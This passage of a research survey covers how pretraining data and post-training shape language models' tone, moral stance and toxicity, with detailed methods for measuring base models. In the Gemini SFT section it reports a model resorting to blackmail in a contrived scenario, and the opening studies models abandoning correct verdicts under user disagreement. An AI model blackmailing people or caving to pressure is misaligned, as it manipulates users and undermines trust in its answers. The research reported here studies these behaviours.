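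Huang and Cai tested models on 240 moral stories. In one, the narrator bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend because the friend is deathly allergic to nuts. Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, once as "wrong" and once as "acceptable", so that all models started from the same answers. The user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark, and asked for the verdict again.

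They took two measures from this. The amount of yielding is the extra probability that a model switches its verdict after disagreement, compared with the neutral remark, averaged over all the stories. If a model switches 30 percent of the time after the neutral remark and 80 percent after disagreement, the amount is 0.5. The item map records the effect of disagreement on each story separately. If two models each yielded on 80 of the 240 stories but had none of those stories in common, their amounts would be similar but their maps would be very different.

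Huang and Cai compared maps by trying to predict the released model's map from an earlier checkpoint. A score of 0 means the checkpoint's own map adds nothing to a prediction based on its answers without pressure, while the released model itself scores 1. The median base model scored 0.03, and the highest 0.31. The amount of yielding changed by a median of 0.11 between the base and released models, rising in some lineages and falling in others. So most of the base models already yielded to users, but their maps were almost no help in predicting which stories would make the released model yield.

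Comparisons between models that share a base also support this conclusion. Hermes-3 and Meta's own assistant are both built on Llama 3.1 8B, but on the peanut story, disagreement raised the chance of switching from 12 to 94 percent for Hermes-3 and only from 49 to 60 percent for Meta's model. In models that went through SFT and DPO, the model's own DPO checkpoint predicted the final map far better than any assistant from the same base did. The exceptions were five Olmo 3 models that went straight to reinforcement learning without SFT. Their base model scored between 0.33 and 0.94, which suggests that SFT and DPO cause most of the change from the base model.

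The figure of 0.03 probably understates how much a released model inherits from its base model, because it leaves out anything that the base model's answers without pressure could already predict. At some pretraining checkpoints, those answers alone explained 30 to 45 percent of the variation in the final map. Maps also changed a lot between neighbouring pretraining checkpoints, so most base models had no stable pattern for a released model to inherit.

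The amount of yielding fits this view less well. In Olmo 3 7B, it jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when instruction data entered the mixture and before any post-training. In Apertus-8B, whose pretraining data also included instruction-style sources, it stayed low until SFT, when it rose from 0.10 to 0.27. Huang and Cai caution that the data, objective and length of training change together, so they can say when yielding rose but not why.

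### SFT in Gemini

For *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's SFT data and skipped the later stages. The resulting models scored much like the released ones on ethical dilemmas, refusals, cheating in a programming task and various behaviours on 50,000 real user prompts. The team concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together, rather than later stages such as reinforcement learning. The experiment does not separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining, and the team warned against applying the result to other model families. One reader suggested in a comment that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak.

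*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, a June 2026 follow-up by the same Google DeepMind team, goes further towards separating the two. The team trained Gemini 3 Flash's base model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data and changed only the answers. Two peculiarities of Gemini, doubting that the year is 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived scenario, persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers but not when the team used Olmo's original answers. The answers must therefore have made the difference.

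The team also tried to remove the date confusion by changing the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's on these prompts removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Apparently the remaining Gemini answers were enough to produce it. This is a problem for the argument that pretraining decides whatever the tuning data leave out, because the rest of the tuning data may decide it instead.

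A third trait, negative emotion after a user repeatedly says an answer is wrong, is closer to tone, and the base model seemed to affect it. Negative emotion fell when the team switched to Olmo's prompts, whichever model wrote the answers. But after training on Olmo's data, Gemini's base model still scored significantly higher than Olmo's. The two base models differ in architecture and much else, so the pretraining mixture is only one possible reason for the difference.

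### Default collapse

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested how far training towards one perspective narrows a model. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it open. They trained models to prefer one side, then tested them on new questions. They measured default collapse, where a model almost always takes one side when nobody specifies a perspective, and steerability, the share of questions on which a model can follow an instruction to answer from either side.

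After three passes of SFT, Llama 3.1 chose the trained side on almost every new question, even when it had originally leaned the other way. This included questions about work and family, which were left out of training. Steerability fell from 88 percent to 0.9 percent. In free text, steerability fell much less. When told to argue for the opposing side, the model still leaned toward that side on average, scoring 5.12 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, down from 6.28.

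The opposing perspective was also easy to bring back. Dierking and colleagues trained the collapsed models to recognize which answer matched which perspective, and steerability returned to 95 percent. The models still chose the trained side by default on 90 percent of questions. The recovery suggests that the earlier training had made the opposing perspective hard to reach but had not erased it, although the recognition exercise closely resembled the steerability test.

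The theory behind their reinforcement learning experiments shows when the starting model should matter. Suppose that answers on one side of an issue earn Δ more reward than answers on the other side, and that training penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. At the optimum,

odds after training = odds before training × e^(βΔ),

where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Take two models that support rent caps in 20 and 80 percent of their answers. If βΔ is 0.5, training in favour of rent caps brings them to 29 and 87 percent, and they remain far apart. If βΔ is 5, they end at 97 and 99.8 percent, and the difference has almost gone.

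The experiments roughly followed this pattern. With a strong penalty (β of 5), Llama 3.1 chose the trained side on 52 percent of questions and mostly kept to the side it had favoured at the start. With a weak penalty (β of 1,000), it chose the trained side on 92 percent. Strong training also amplified small majorities. When 45 percent of the preference labels favoured the opposing side, the model still chose the majority's side on 70 percent of questions.

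Real post-training is rarely so one-sided, and Dierking and colleagues do not present their set-up as representative of commercial models. At least one of their starting models, GPT-4.1 mini, was already an assistant. Still, the formula makes the view fairly precise: post-training decides a model's stance on an issue if it clearly rewards one side and the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak. If the reward favours neither side, Δ is zero and the starting odds do not change.

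### One mixture followed through many stages

These studies mostly measure how far post-training moves a model from where it started. The effect of the mixture is how far apart two models end up if they start from different mixtures. Suppose post-training lowers one model's share of hostile answers from 54 to 6 percent, a drop of 48 points. Another base model, pretrained on less forum text, might start at 37 percent and end at either 6 or 2 percent. The 48-point drop is compatible with both outcomes, but in the second case the first model would write three times as many hostile answers as the other.

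Sun and colleagues followed a single mixture, so they cannot show what effect another would have had. Huang and Cai covered many mixtures, but their lineages also differ in size, architecture, length of training and post-training data. Bhatia and colleagues left the contribution of pretraining to future work. One base model can produce very different assistants, which is good evidence that post-training matters, but the mixture could still have a large effect. To test whether post-training makes different base models alike, researchers would need to train base models that differ only in their mixture, then post-train them identically.

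## The view that a base model has no stance of its own, and how one is measured

The two views so far assume that a base model has a tone or a stance, which post-training then keeps or replaces. Sceptics doubt that it has either, because a base model continues whatever text it gets. The same model will probably attack rent caps after "As a landlord, I think rent caps are" and defend them after "As a tenant, I think rent caps are". In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first large opinion surveys of language models, but they say in a footnote that they do not think models have opinions of their own. They take the answers to reflect the people who shaped the models.

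A questionnaire has the same problem because it is also a prompt. A score could come from the wording of the question, the order of the answers, or the researcher's rule for turning rambling text into a valid answer. Two base models might then score differently for reasons unrelated to tone or morals, and researchers running a mixture ablation would attribute the difference to the data. How serious this is depends on the method.

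### Multiple-choice questions

Most surveys of models use multiple-choice questions. The prompt gives a question, lists the possible answers, labeled A, B and so on, and ends with "Answer:". The researcher takes the probability the model assigns to each letter as the next token and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. Personality inventories for language models, such as the Machine Personality Inventory (MPI) and TRAIT, also use fixed options.

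Suppose a base model is asked "Should cities cap rents?", with "Yes" as option A and "No" as option B, and it gives A a probability of 0.80. The researcher then swaps the answers, so that A means "No", and the model gives A a probability of 0.70, which leaves 0.30 for "Yes". Averaged over both orders, the probability is 0.55 for "Yes" and 0.75 for the letter A, so most of the apparent support for rent caps in the first order came from the model's bias toward the letter A.

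Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, measured this tendency in 43 models with 110 million to 175 billion parameters, using 25 questions from a US census survey. For a question with k options, they define

A-bias = P(the model picks "A") − 1/k,

where the probability is an average over all orders of the answers. In the rent-cap example it is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. Every model had a substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in the small ones. Tuned models had about as much of it as base models.

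Averaging over all orders removes the bias, but the base models' adjusted answers were then close to an even split on every question, whatever the size of the model. This included a question asking whether the respondent has given birth in the past 12 months, to which most Americans answer no. An even split on a political question is therefore poor evidence of neutrality. The models may have had no leaning, or they may have failed to connect the letters with the answers, and this test cannot distinguish the two.

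The bias does not always favour the same position. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for a small tuned model, Phi-3-mini, and the average rating moved by about 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale, which suggests a bias toward later options. A fixed correction for the letter A would have made this bias worse. The study instead reversed the order for half of the samples.

Prompt wording also affects scores, even in large tuned models. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024), which introduced TRAIT, reports scores under three prompt templates. Claude Opus scored 49.7, 55.1 and 58.7 for openness, and GPT-4 scored 33.7, 33.5 and 38.6 for extraversion. A mixture effect of a few points would be hard to distinguish from the effect of changing the template. TRAIT's check for refusals also suits base models badly, because it accepts any output that contains an option's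 symbol or text. A base model that continues with another quiz question instead of answering, with its own options A and B, could pass.

### Opinion polls and political tests

Santurkar and colleagues put 1,498 questions from polls by the Pew Research Center to nine models, four of which they classed as base models, and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. Their alignment score uses the Wasserstein distance W, the least amount of probability that has to move, multiplied by how far it moves along the answer scale, to turn one distribution into the other. For a question with N ordered answers,

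alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1),

and the score for a group is the average over all questions. Identical distributions score 1.

Among ideological groups, all four base models were closest to moderates, and among income groups they were closest to people with low incomes. OpenAI's base model ada scored 0.822 with moderates, 0.811 with very conservative people and 0.791 with very liberal people. The tuned model text-davinci-003 scored lower with every ideological group, but was closest to liberals (0.721) and furthest from very conservative people (0.661). Santurkar and colleagues suggested that the base models resembled one another because all had learned from snapshots of the internet, and so from similar pools of writers.

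Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues have a simpler explanation, which is that a model with no opinions appears to agree most with whichever group is most evenly divided. Suppose a model gives each of four answers a probability of 0.25, regardless of the question. Its alignment is 0.83 with a group that splits 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, but 0.63 with a group that splits 70, 20, 10 and 0 percent. In the Pew polls, moderates, people with low incomes, Protestants and Catholics were the most evenly divided groups in their categories. People over 65 and widowed people, whom Santurkar and colleagues found all the models represented poorly, were the least evenly divided in theirs. Repeating the analysis with the answers in different orders, as Santurkar and colleagues did, does not remove this problem.

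Political tests have found even less evidence of a stance in base models. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 online political tests to 24 tuned models and five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, ten times each. He ended many prompts with a phrase such as "I select the answer:" to push the models towards a valid choice. GPT-3.5 then matched each response to one of the allowed answers. Most tests placed the tuned models left of centre. The base models scored near the centre, and their scores were mostly indistinguishable from those of random answers.

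Rozado calls this part of his results inconclusive because of the quality of the base models' answers. On average, 42 percent of their responses were unusable, compared with 11 percent for the tuned models. When he dropped the closing phrase, lowered the sampling temperature and allowed longer answers, the figures rose to 60 and 20 percent. Even the usable answers were doubtful. Rozado's own reading of a sample agreed with GPT-3.5's 93 percent of the time for tuned models, but only 56 percent of the time for base models. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.91 for tuned models and 0.41 for base models.

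Retries can hide invalid responses. Rozado tried each item up to ten times until he got a valid one. If each attempt independently had a 42 percent chance of failing, all ten would fail on only about one item in 6,000, so the finished test would look complete. A score near the centre could also come either from moderate answers throughout or from left-wing and right-wing answers that cancel out, which is how Rozado explained the base models' scores.

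There is some evidence that the tests missed a real leaning. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) again found base models near the centre on three political tests, but its three other methods showed a very mild lean to the left. The paper suggests that incoherent answers added noise to the tests. Base models trained on instruction data during midtraining, as Olmo 3 is, probably give fewer unusable answers than GPT-3 did, but their answers might then reflect that instruction data more than the rest of the mixture.

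### Comparing two completions

A researcher can avoid letters and answer formats by asking which of two sentences the model finds more probable. Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, used sentences such as "In {country}, {topic} is {judgment}" and "People in {country} believe {topic} is {judgment}". They filled the last slot with five pairs of opposites, including "ethical" and "unethical", and "always justifiable" and "never justifiable". The score for a country and topic is the average of

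Δ = log p(approving sentence) − log p(disapproving sentence).

Suppose "In Brazil, getting a divorce is ethical" has a log probability of −20.3 and the version with "unethical" has −21.0. Then Δ is 0.7, and the approving sentence is about twice as probable. But some of this difference may come from the words alone. If the log probability of "In Brazil, it is ethical" is already 0.5 higher than that of "In Brazil, it is unethical", subtracting this baseline leaves only 0.2 for divorce, a factor of about 1.2. This correction is essential in a mixture ablation because a corpus with more philosophy papers might make "unethical" more common in every context, which would change Δ on all topics without any change of stance.

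Mohammadi and colleagues compared the scores with average answers from the World Values Survey (19 kinds of behaviour in 55 countries) and a 2013 Pew survey (eight moral issues in 39 countries). The table gives the correlations for the models that are clearly base or tuned, but includes only some of the tuned ones. The paper does not state which variants of Qwen, Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B it used, so their results cannot be assigned to either group.

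| Model | Type | World Values Survey | Pew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117M | Base | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| GPT-2, 355M | Base | 0.16 | −0.09 |
| GPT-2, 774M | Base | 0.01 | −0.26 |
| OPT, 125M | Base | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| OPT, 350M | Base | −0.16 | −0.33 |
| GPT-NeoX, 20B | Base | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| BLOOM, 176B | Base | −0.05 | No result |
| Gemma 2, 9B | Tuned | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | Tuned | 0.04 | −0.04 |
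| GPT-4o | Tuned | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The base models did badly, but most of them are also small and old, and one of the larger tuned models did no better. Mohammadi and colleagues used a different method for GPT-4o, asking it for a number between −1 and +1, because its developer does not reveal the necessary probabilities. They also recoded missing answers in the World Values Survey as 0, on a scale where 1 means "never justifiable". If those zeros entered the averages, countries with many missing answers would look stricter than they are.

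The larger problem is that these sentences concern what people in a country think. A model could predict correctly that Spaniards accept divorce and still write hostile essays about it. A model with a firm moral outlook unlike that of any country could have a correlation of zero. The low figures are therefore weak evidence about whether base models have a stance. The same method comes closer to measuring a stance if the sentences don't mention a country, and it suits base models because it needs only the probability they assign to a text. But it returns a number for any pair of sentences, even when the model has learned nothing about the subject, so researchers can't use invalid answers to detect such cases.

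### Scoring free continuations

Measuring tone and hedging requires text that the model writes itself. One way to get it is to have the model continue a story, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did to build their persona vectors. For example, they turned a question about what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet into the opening of a story in which a character called Alex finds one. To get examples of evil behaviour, they first described Alex as someone who intends to cause harm. A judge model then scored each continuation from 0 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence.

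A judge might score the continuation "he kept the cash and returned the empty wallet" 85 for evil and 95 for coherence. If the prompt had described Alex as harmful, that evil score would show only that the model can write a bad character, but after a neutral opening it would be evidence of a default. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested 20 separate neutral prompts with ten continuations each, and measured the effect of an intervention against the model's ordinary score on them. That baseline is close to the quantity to compare in a mixture ablation. They also compared the judge's scores with human ratings and with a second judge model's scores.

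Two hundred continuations drawn from 20 prompts, ten from each, provide less evidence than 200 independent ones, because continuations of the same prompt resemble each other. Suppose 15 percent are hostile. If all 200 were independent, the standard error would be about 2.5 percentage points. If the correlation between continuations of the same prompt is 0.3, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and the standard error is about 4.9 points. Using 200 prompts with one continuation each would avoid most of this loss of precision without requiring more continuations. Moskvoretskii and colleagues accounted for the problem by testing differences across prompts, pairing each prompt with itself.

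A coherence threshold can also distort a comparison between two models that differ in fluency. If one model produces more gibberish after forum-like prompts, the threshold removes more of its forum-like text, and the model seems more polite than it is. A report of the score therefore has to include the number of discarded continuations for each model and type of prompt.

### Projecting activations onto a direction

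Some researchers examine a model's internal activations instead of its output. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, studied whether models distinguish moral goodness from good grammar and high price. They asked tuned models to rate sentences from −10 to +10. For base models they used only activations, because base models perform poorly on rating scales.

They built a moral direction in the same way as a persona vector, by subtracting the average activation for 48 sentences about bad deeds from the average for 48 about good ones. A new sentence's position on the moral scale is the inner product of its activation with this direction. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but this example uses two. If the averages are (3, 2) for good deeds and (0, −2) for bad ones, the difference is (3, 4), which becomes (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. A sentence about donating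 a kidney with activation (2, 1) would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. A sentence about selling fake cancer drugs with activation (1, −1) would score −0.2.

Such a direction could easily capture something other than morality, so Cho and colleagues tested it on new material. Its scores correlated with human ratings of 464 moral scenarios, but not with the size of animals or the temperature of US states. The grammar direction also responded to whether a sentence described a good or a bad deed, although people rated grammaticality and morality almost independently. Moral and grammatical scores were correlated in both the base and the tuned versions of the three models they compared. Measuring tone in the same way carries a similar risk, because a direction meant to separate polished from sloppy writing might partly measure whether the text describes good or bad deeds.

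Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for finer distinctions in seven pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation they built a direction from about 200 short scenarios, then used it to score Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. They used breaches of mere social convention as a control.

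In all seven base models, all five directions separated the moral posts from the control. The two sets of scores differed by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. In every case a random moral post outscored a random control more than 55 percent of the time, but the lowest rates were close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Yu and colleagues report each result at the network layer where the separation was largest, which tends to inflate the figures.

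Post-training changed these separations differently in different models. The separation for care grew by 0.35 in Llama 3.1 8B, while all five separations shrank in Qwen2.5 7B. This supports the claim that the base models had already learned the distinctions from text, and that each developer's post-training then strengthened or weakened them.

The directions also affect the models' output. When Yu and colleagues added one to the activations, answers on a moral questionnaire shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added, in 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation. But this measures how a model responds to an intervention on its activations, while a mixture ablation requires measuring the model's stance without one. The questionnaire also used a rating scale, the format that Cho and colleagues had avoided for base models.

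The persona vectors in Olmo 3 may form before the 0.22 percent mark, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract them only after the model began writing coherent text. The vectors also kept changing direction during pretraining. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. A direction learned in one base model therefore can't be assumed to measure the same thing in another. A researcher would have to learn it separately in each model and check both versions on the same labelled texts.

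### Encoding a concept and endorsing it

None of this internal evidence refutes the sceptics. A model has to recognize that a text is about authority to predict the next word of either a sermon on obedience or an anarchist's reply. A clear authority direction therefore shows that the model distinguishes such texts from others, but not whether it would write the sermon or the reply more often.

But the sceptics' argument proves less than it seems to. It is true that a base model's stance changes with the prompt. A researcher can still fix a large set of neutral prompts, D, and define

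S(M, D) = the average stance of model M's continuations over all prompts in D.

S depends on the prompts, so it is not an opinion in the way a person has one. But if two models get the same prompts, and 22 percent of one model's continuations support rent caps compared with 14 percent of the other's, the gap reflects a difference between the models. If the gap reappears with a new set of neutral prompts, the difference is also stable. S would be worth measuring even if the sceptics are right that a base model has no stance of its own. If a model's output is a weighted mix of its sources' voices, as the source-mixture formula assumes, then S reflects the weights, which a mixture ablation varies.

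It is less certain whether such averages are stable in practice. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) found that base models were more consistent than tuned ones. They used GPT-4 to help write about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, and measured how much a model's answer probabilities varied between related questions on a topic. A score of zero means no variation, and the maximum is about 0.46 when there are two possible answers. On controversial US topics, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 averaged 0.12 as a base model and 0.19 after tuning. Human participants averaged 0.29.

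A model that splits its answers evenly on every question would score zero, which counts as perfect consistency. Given the even splits that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found, the base model's consistency may partly reflect the lack of a stance. Its scores across topics fit this explanation. The tuned model varied by about 0.4 on euthanasia and not at all on women's rights, much as people do, while the base model scored about 0.2 and 0.1. Moore and colleagues did find less order bias in most of their larger models, so the explanation may not hold for all of them, and they call consistency necessary but not sufficient for having a value. A consistency score is much more informative alongside the average answer, because 90% support on every paraphrase shows a stable stance, while 50% on every paraphrase could mean the model has none.

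### The minimum for a credible measurement

Each multiple-choice item should be asked with its options in every order, or in a random sample of orders when there are many, and the results averaged. Each item also needs several paraphrases. If a model answers "Should cities cap rents?" and "Is it right for a city to limit rents?" very differently, neither answer measures its stance. The questions should also be put in several prompt templates, because one template can shift a score as much as the data mixture does. Both models must get the same set of prompts.

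Negated items help reveal whether a model tends to agree with any statement it is given. Suppose a model agrees with "Rent caps are fair" 70 percent of the time and with "Rent caps are unfair" 60 percent of the time. Disagreement with the second statement counts as support, so support is (70 + 40) / 2 = 55 percent, and most of the first result's lead over 50 percent came from the tendency to agree. Existing question sets are open to this bias. "Yes" meant support for the topic in 65 percent of Moore and colleagues' controversial questions about the US and in 94 percent of the uncontroversial ones, so a model that always answered yes would appear to support most topics consistently.

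Finally, a study has to count invalid answers before any retries and report them for each model. Suppose 60 percent of the valid answers support rent caps. If 11 percent of all answers are invalid, as for Rozado's tuned models, true support is between 53 and 64 percent. At the base models' rate of 42 percent, it is between 35 and 77 percent, so the missing answers alone could account for a ten-point difference between two mixtures.

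## Whether changing the sources changes tone

The best evidence that a base model's tone depends on its sources concerns toxicity, meaning insults, threats, profanity and attacks on groups of people. Researchers have trained models from scratch on more and less toxic text and compared the models' outputs. Measuring toxicity also avoids most of the problems with questionnaires, because the model only has to continue a prompt and a classifier scores the result. For warmth, formality and other aspects of tone, there is much less evidence, and it comes mainly from personality inventories.

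### Removing toxic text

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 and the Pile that differed in the age of the text, the filtering or the sources. They filtered for toxicity with Jigsaw's Perspective API, a classifier which was trained on comments from online forums and scores text from 0 to 1. They removed every document that scored above a threshold, which they lowered in steps from 0.95 to 0.3 across versions. In another version, they removed the least toxic documents instead.

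Each model then continued excerpts of web text, 25 times per excerpt, and a continuation counted as toxic if Perspective scored it at 0.5 or more. The first two results columns below show the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. The last column shows the average share of continuations that were toxic after prompts about gender, race and religion, with a 95 percent confidence interval.

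| Version of C4 | Data kept | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts | Prompts about groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic documents removed | 92% | 49.6% | 87.8% | 4.8% ± 0.8 |
| Unfiltered | 100% | 41.8% | 84.6% | 3.9% ± 0.7 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 86% | 34.8% | 71.3% | 2.4% ± 0.5 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 76% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% ± 0.4 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 61% | 19.8% | 55.0% | 1.2% ± 0.3 |
| Documents with listed bad words removed | 79% | 31.8% | 74.7% | 2.3% ± 0.5 |

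Toxic output falls steadily as the filter gets stricter. The absolute rates look high because they include every prompt with at least one toxic continuation out of 25. If every harmless prompt carried the same risk, a drop from 41.8 to 19.8 percent of prompts would mean a drop from about 2.1 to 0.9 percent of individual continuations.

One weakness is that the same classifier, Perspective, was used both to select the training text and to score the output. A model might learn to avoid the words that raise Perspective's scores while its output stays just as contemptuous in other ways. Filtering with a list of bad words doesn't use Perspective and still reduced toxic output considerably, but this is only a partial check because profanity is one of the things Perspective scores.

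Losing data cannot by itself explain the pattern, since removing the least toxic 8 percent had the opposite effect. A stricter control would change the same amount of text at random. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) used such a control to study stereotypes rather than tone. Adding a gender-swapped copy of every training sentence with a gendered word clearly reduced a small model's preference for stereotyped sentences. Duplicating the same number of random sentences reduced it only slightly.

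Longpre and colleagues also tested a quality filter, a classifier that favours pages resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. To their surprise, the filter seemed to make the models more toxic. After harmless prompts, the toxicity rate rose from 41.8 percent to between 44.0 and 46.0 percent, depending on the filter's threshold. The books in the Pile might be the reason, because they scored high on quality but also contained an unusually large amount of profanity and sexual content.

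But the reverse filter, which removed the highest-quality pages, also raised the rate, to 44.3 percent. When every change to the data gives a higher figure than the baseline, the baseline may have come out low by chance. Results on the prompts about groups also suggest this, since unfiltered C4 scored 3.4 percent in the quality comparison but 3.9 percent in the toxicity comparison, while the quality-filtered versions scored between 3.8 and 4.3. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford to repeat their experiments. The toxicity filter's effect is too large to be explained by chance variation in the baseline, but the quality filter's effect may not be.

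### Removing Wikipedia

The same study is one of the few to test how an encyclopedia affects tone. Longpre and colleagues divided the Pile into nine groups of sources and trained a separate model without each group. Leaving out the books lowered toxic output by 6.2 percent of its original value, averaged over the three measures, and leaving out pages that Reddit users had linked to lowered it by 5.2 percent. Leaving out Wikipedia raised toxic output by 4.2 percent, the largest rise for any group.

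Toxicity would be expected to rise when Wikipedia is removed, because its text has about half as much profanity as the Pile as a whole, but the size of the rise is harder to believe. Wikipedia made up only 2.1 percent of the data, so even if it never led to a toxic continuation, the source-mixture formula implies that removing it should raise the toxic rate on a neutral prompt by about 2 percent in relative terms. The share of harmless prompts with at least one toxic continuation rose from 45.4 to 49.4 percent. This corresponds to a rise from about 2.4 to 2.7 percent of single continuations, which is some six times the increase the formula allows.

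Under the formula, the effect could be larger if the prompts read like encyclopedia entries, since Wikipedia would then have more weight than its share of the data. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, because the baseline is uncertain by about a point (the paper elsewhere gives 44.4 percent for the full Pile instead of 45.4) and nobody has trained a second model without Wikipedia.

### Adding 4chan

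Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the effect of adding toxic data. They trained the 1-billion-parameter Olmo model on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus enough posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to make up 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 percent of the data. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds. They measured toxicity using 3,000 prompts from Toxigen, which concerns demographic groups, and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, where Longpre and colleagues also got their web excerpts. Perspective again scored the output, this time from 0 to 100.

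Without any further treatment, the models became more toxic as the share of 4chan rose from 0 to 20 percent. But the same experiment also tested several ways of making the models less toxic, and these reversed the order:

| Treatment | Toxigen, no 4chan | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
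| Request for respectful text in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Steering here means changing the model's activations while it generates text. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each attention head, a small component of the network, to tell toxic from harmless text. They then shifted the activations of the 30 heads whose classifiers worked best, moving them away from the direction associated with toxic text.

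Their explanation for the reversal is that a model needs to see enough toxic text to represent toxicity separately from other things. A network has fewer dimensions than it has features to represent, so the directions for different features overlap. They define the entanglement of feature i, with direction v_i of length 1, as

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|,

the largest overlap with any other feature. In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was highly entangled, and its entanglement fell to about the level of the others as it became more common. If toxicity overlaps with, say, informality, then pushing a model away from toxicity also makes it stiffer, and a strong push damages its writing. In the Olmo models, the classifiers did detect toxicity more accurately after training with 25 percent 4chan than after training on C4 alone,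 though only by about one percentage point on average.

Steering also damages the writing, which Li and colleagues measured as the loss on ordinary web text. Strong steering raised the loss from 2.62 to 3.23 for the model with 10 percent 4chan, but only from 2.60 to 2.88 for the clean model. The same strength of steering therefore did more harm to the 4chan model, even though its representation is supposedly cleaner. But the 4chan model still had a lower Toxigen score when the losses were similar. With medium steering, it had a loss of 2.85 and a Toxigen score of 8.2, against 2.88 and 19.8 for the clean model with strong steering.

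With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10 percent of the pretraining data, and it rose beyond that. After DPO, the best share was 10 or 15 percent, depending on the prompts. After SFT, the differences were only about two points and could be noise.

In both studies, base models produced more toxic output when their training data contained more toxic text, whether the researchers removed such text or added it. It is less clear which features of the 4chan posts were responsible in Li and colleagues' study. The posts are short, informal and argumentative as well as abusive, and they come from a board called "Politically Incorrect", so adding them changed register, topic and political stance along with toxicity. The mixtures with more 4chan text were also larger, because the amount of C4 stayed the same. Training a model with an equal amount of polite forum text instead would help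 separate these causes.

The reversal after DPO shows that a base model's tone can be a poor predictor of the assistant's tone. A developer who compared the two base models would have chosen the clean one and ended up with the more toxic assistant.

### Early attempts to score a corpus's personality

Toxicity covers only the hostile end of tone. To cover more of it, some researchers have used the Big Five, the traits psychologists use to describe human personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models* (Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula, 2022) was among the first papers to apply them to training data as well as to models. It used a classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another. For each passage, the classifier judged whether statements such as "This response is characterized by agreeableness"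 followed from the text.

In Karra and colleagues' sample of English Wikipedia, the most prominent trait was agreeableness, followed by extraversion. The same two traits were the most prominent in BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels and other books. An encyclopedia would not be expected to score as agreeable and outgoing, which suggests that the classifier partly responded to something other than the manner of the writing. When the researchers gave it whole documents, it rated most of them close to neutral.

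Karra and colleagues also compared GPT-2 with a sample of the web text it was trained on. When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, its trait scores nearly matched those of the corpus. The distance between the two distributions of extraversion scores was 0.05, but it rose to 0.63 when the prompts were questionnaire statements such as "I don't talk a lot". They trusted the questionnaire more, arguing that unprompted text is mostly factual and shows little personality. The unprompted result seems more relevant to whether tone follows the data, because a first-person statement about one's character steers the model toward a particular kind of text. But that result shows only that one model's traits resembled those of its corpus.

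Transformer-XL, another of their models, fits the idea less well. It was trained on Wikipedia articles in which conscientiousness was the least prominent trait, yet conscientiousness was its second-highest score on the questionnaire.

### Personality scores after continued pretraining

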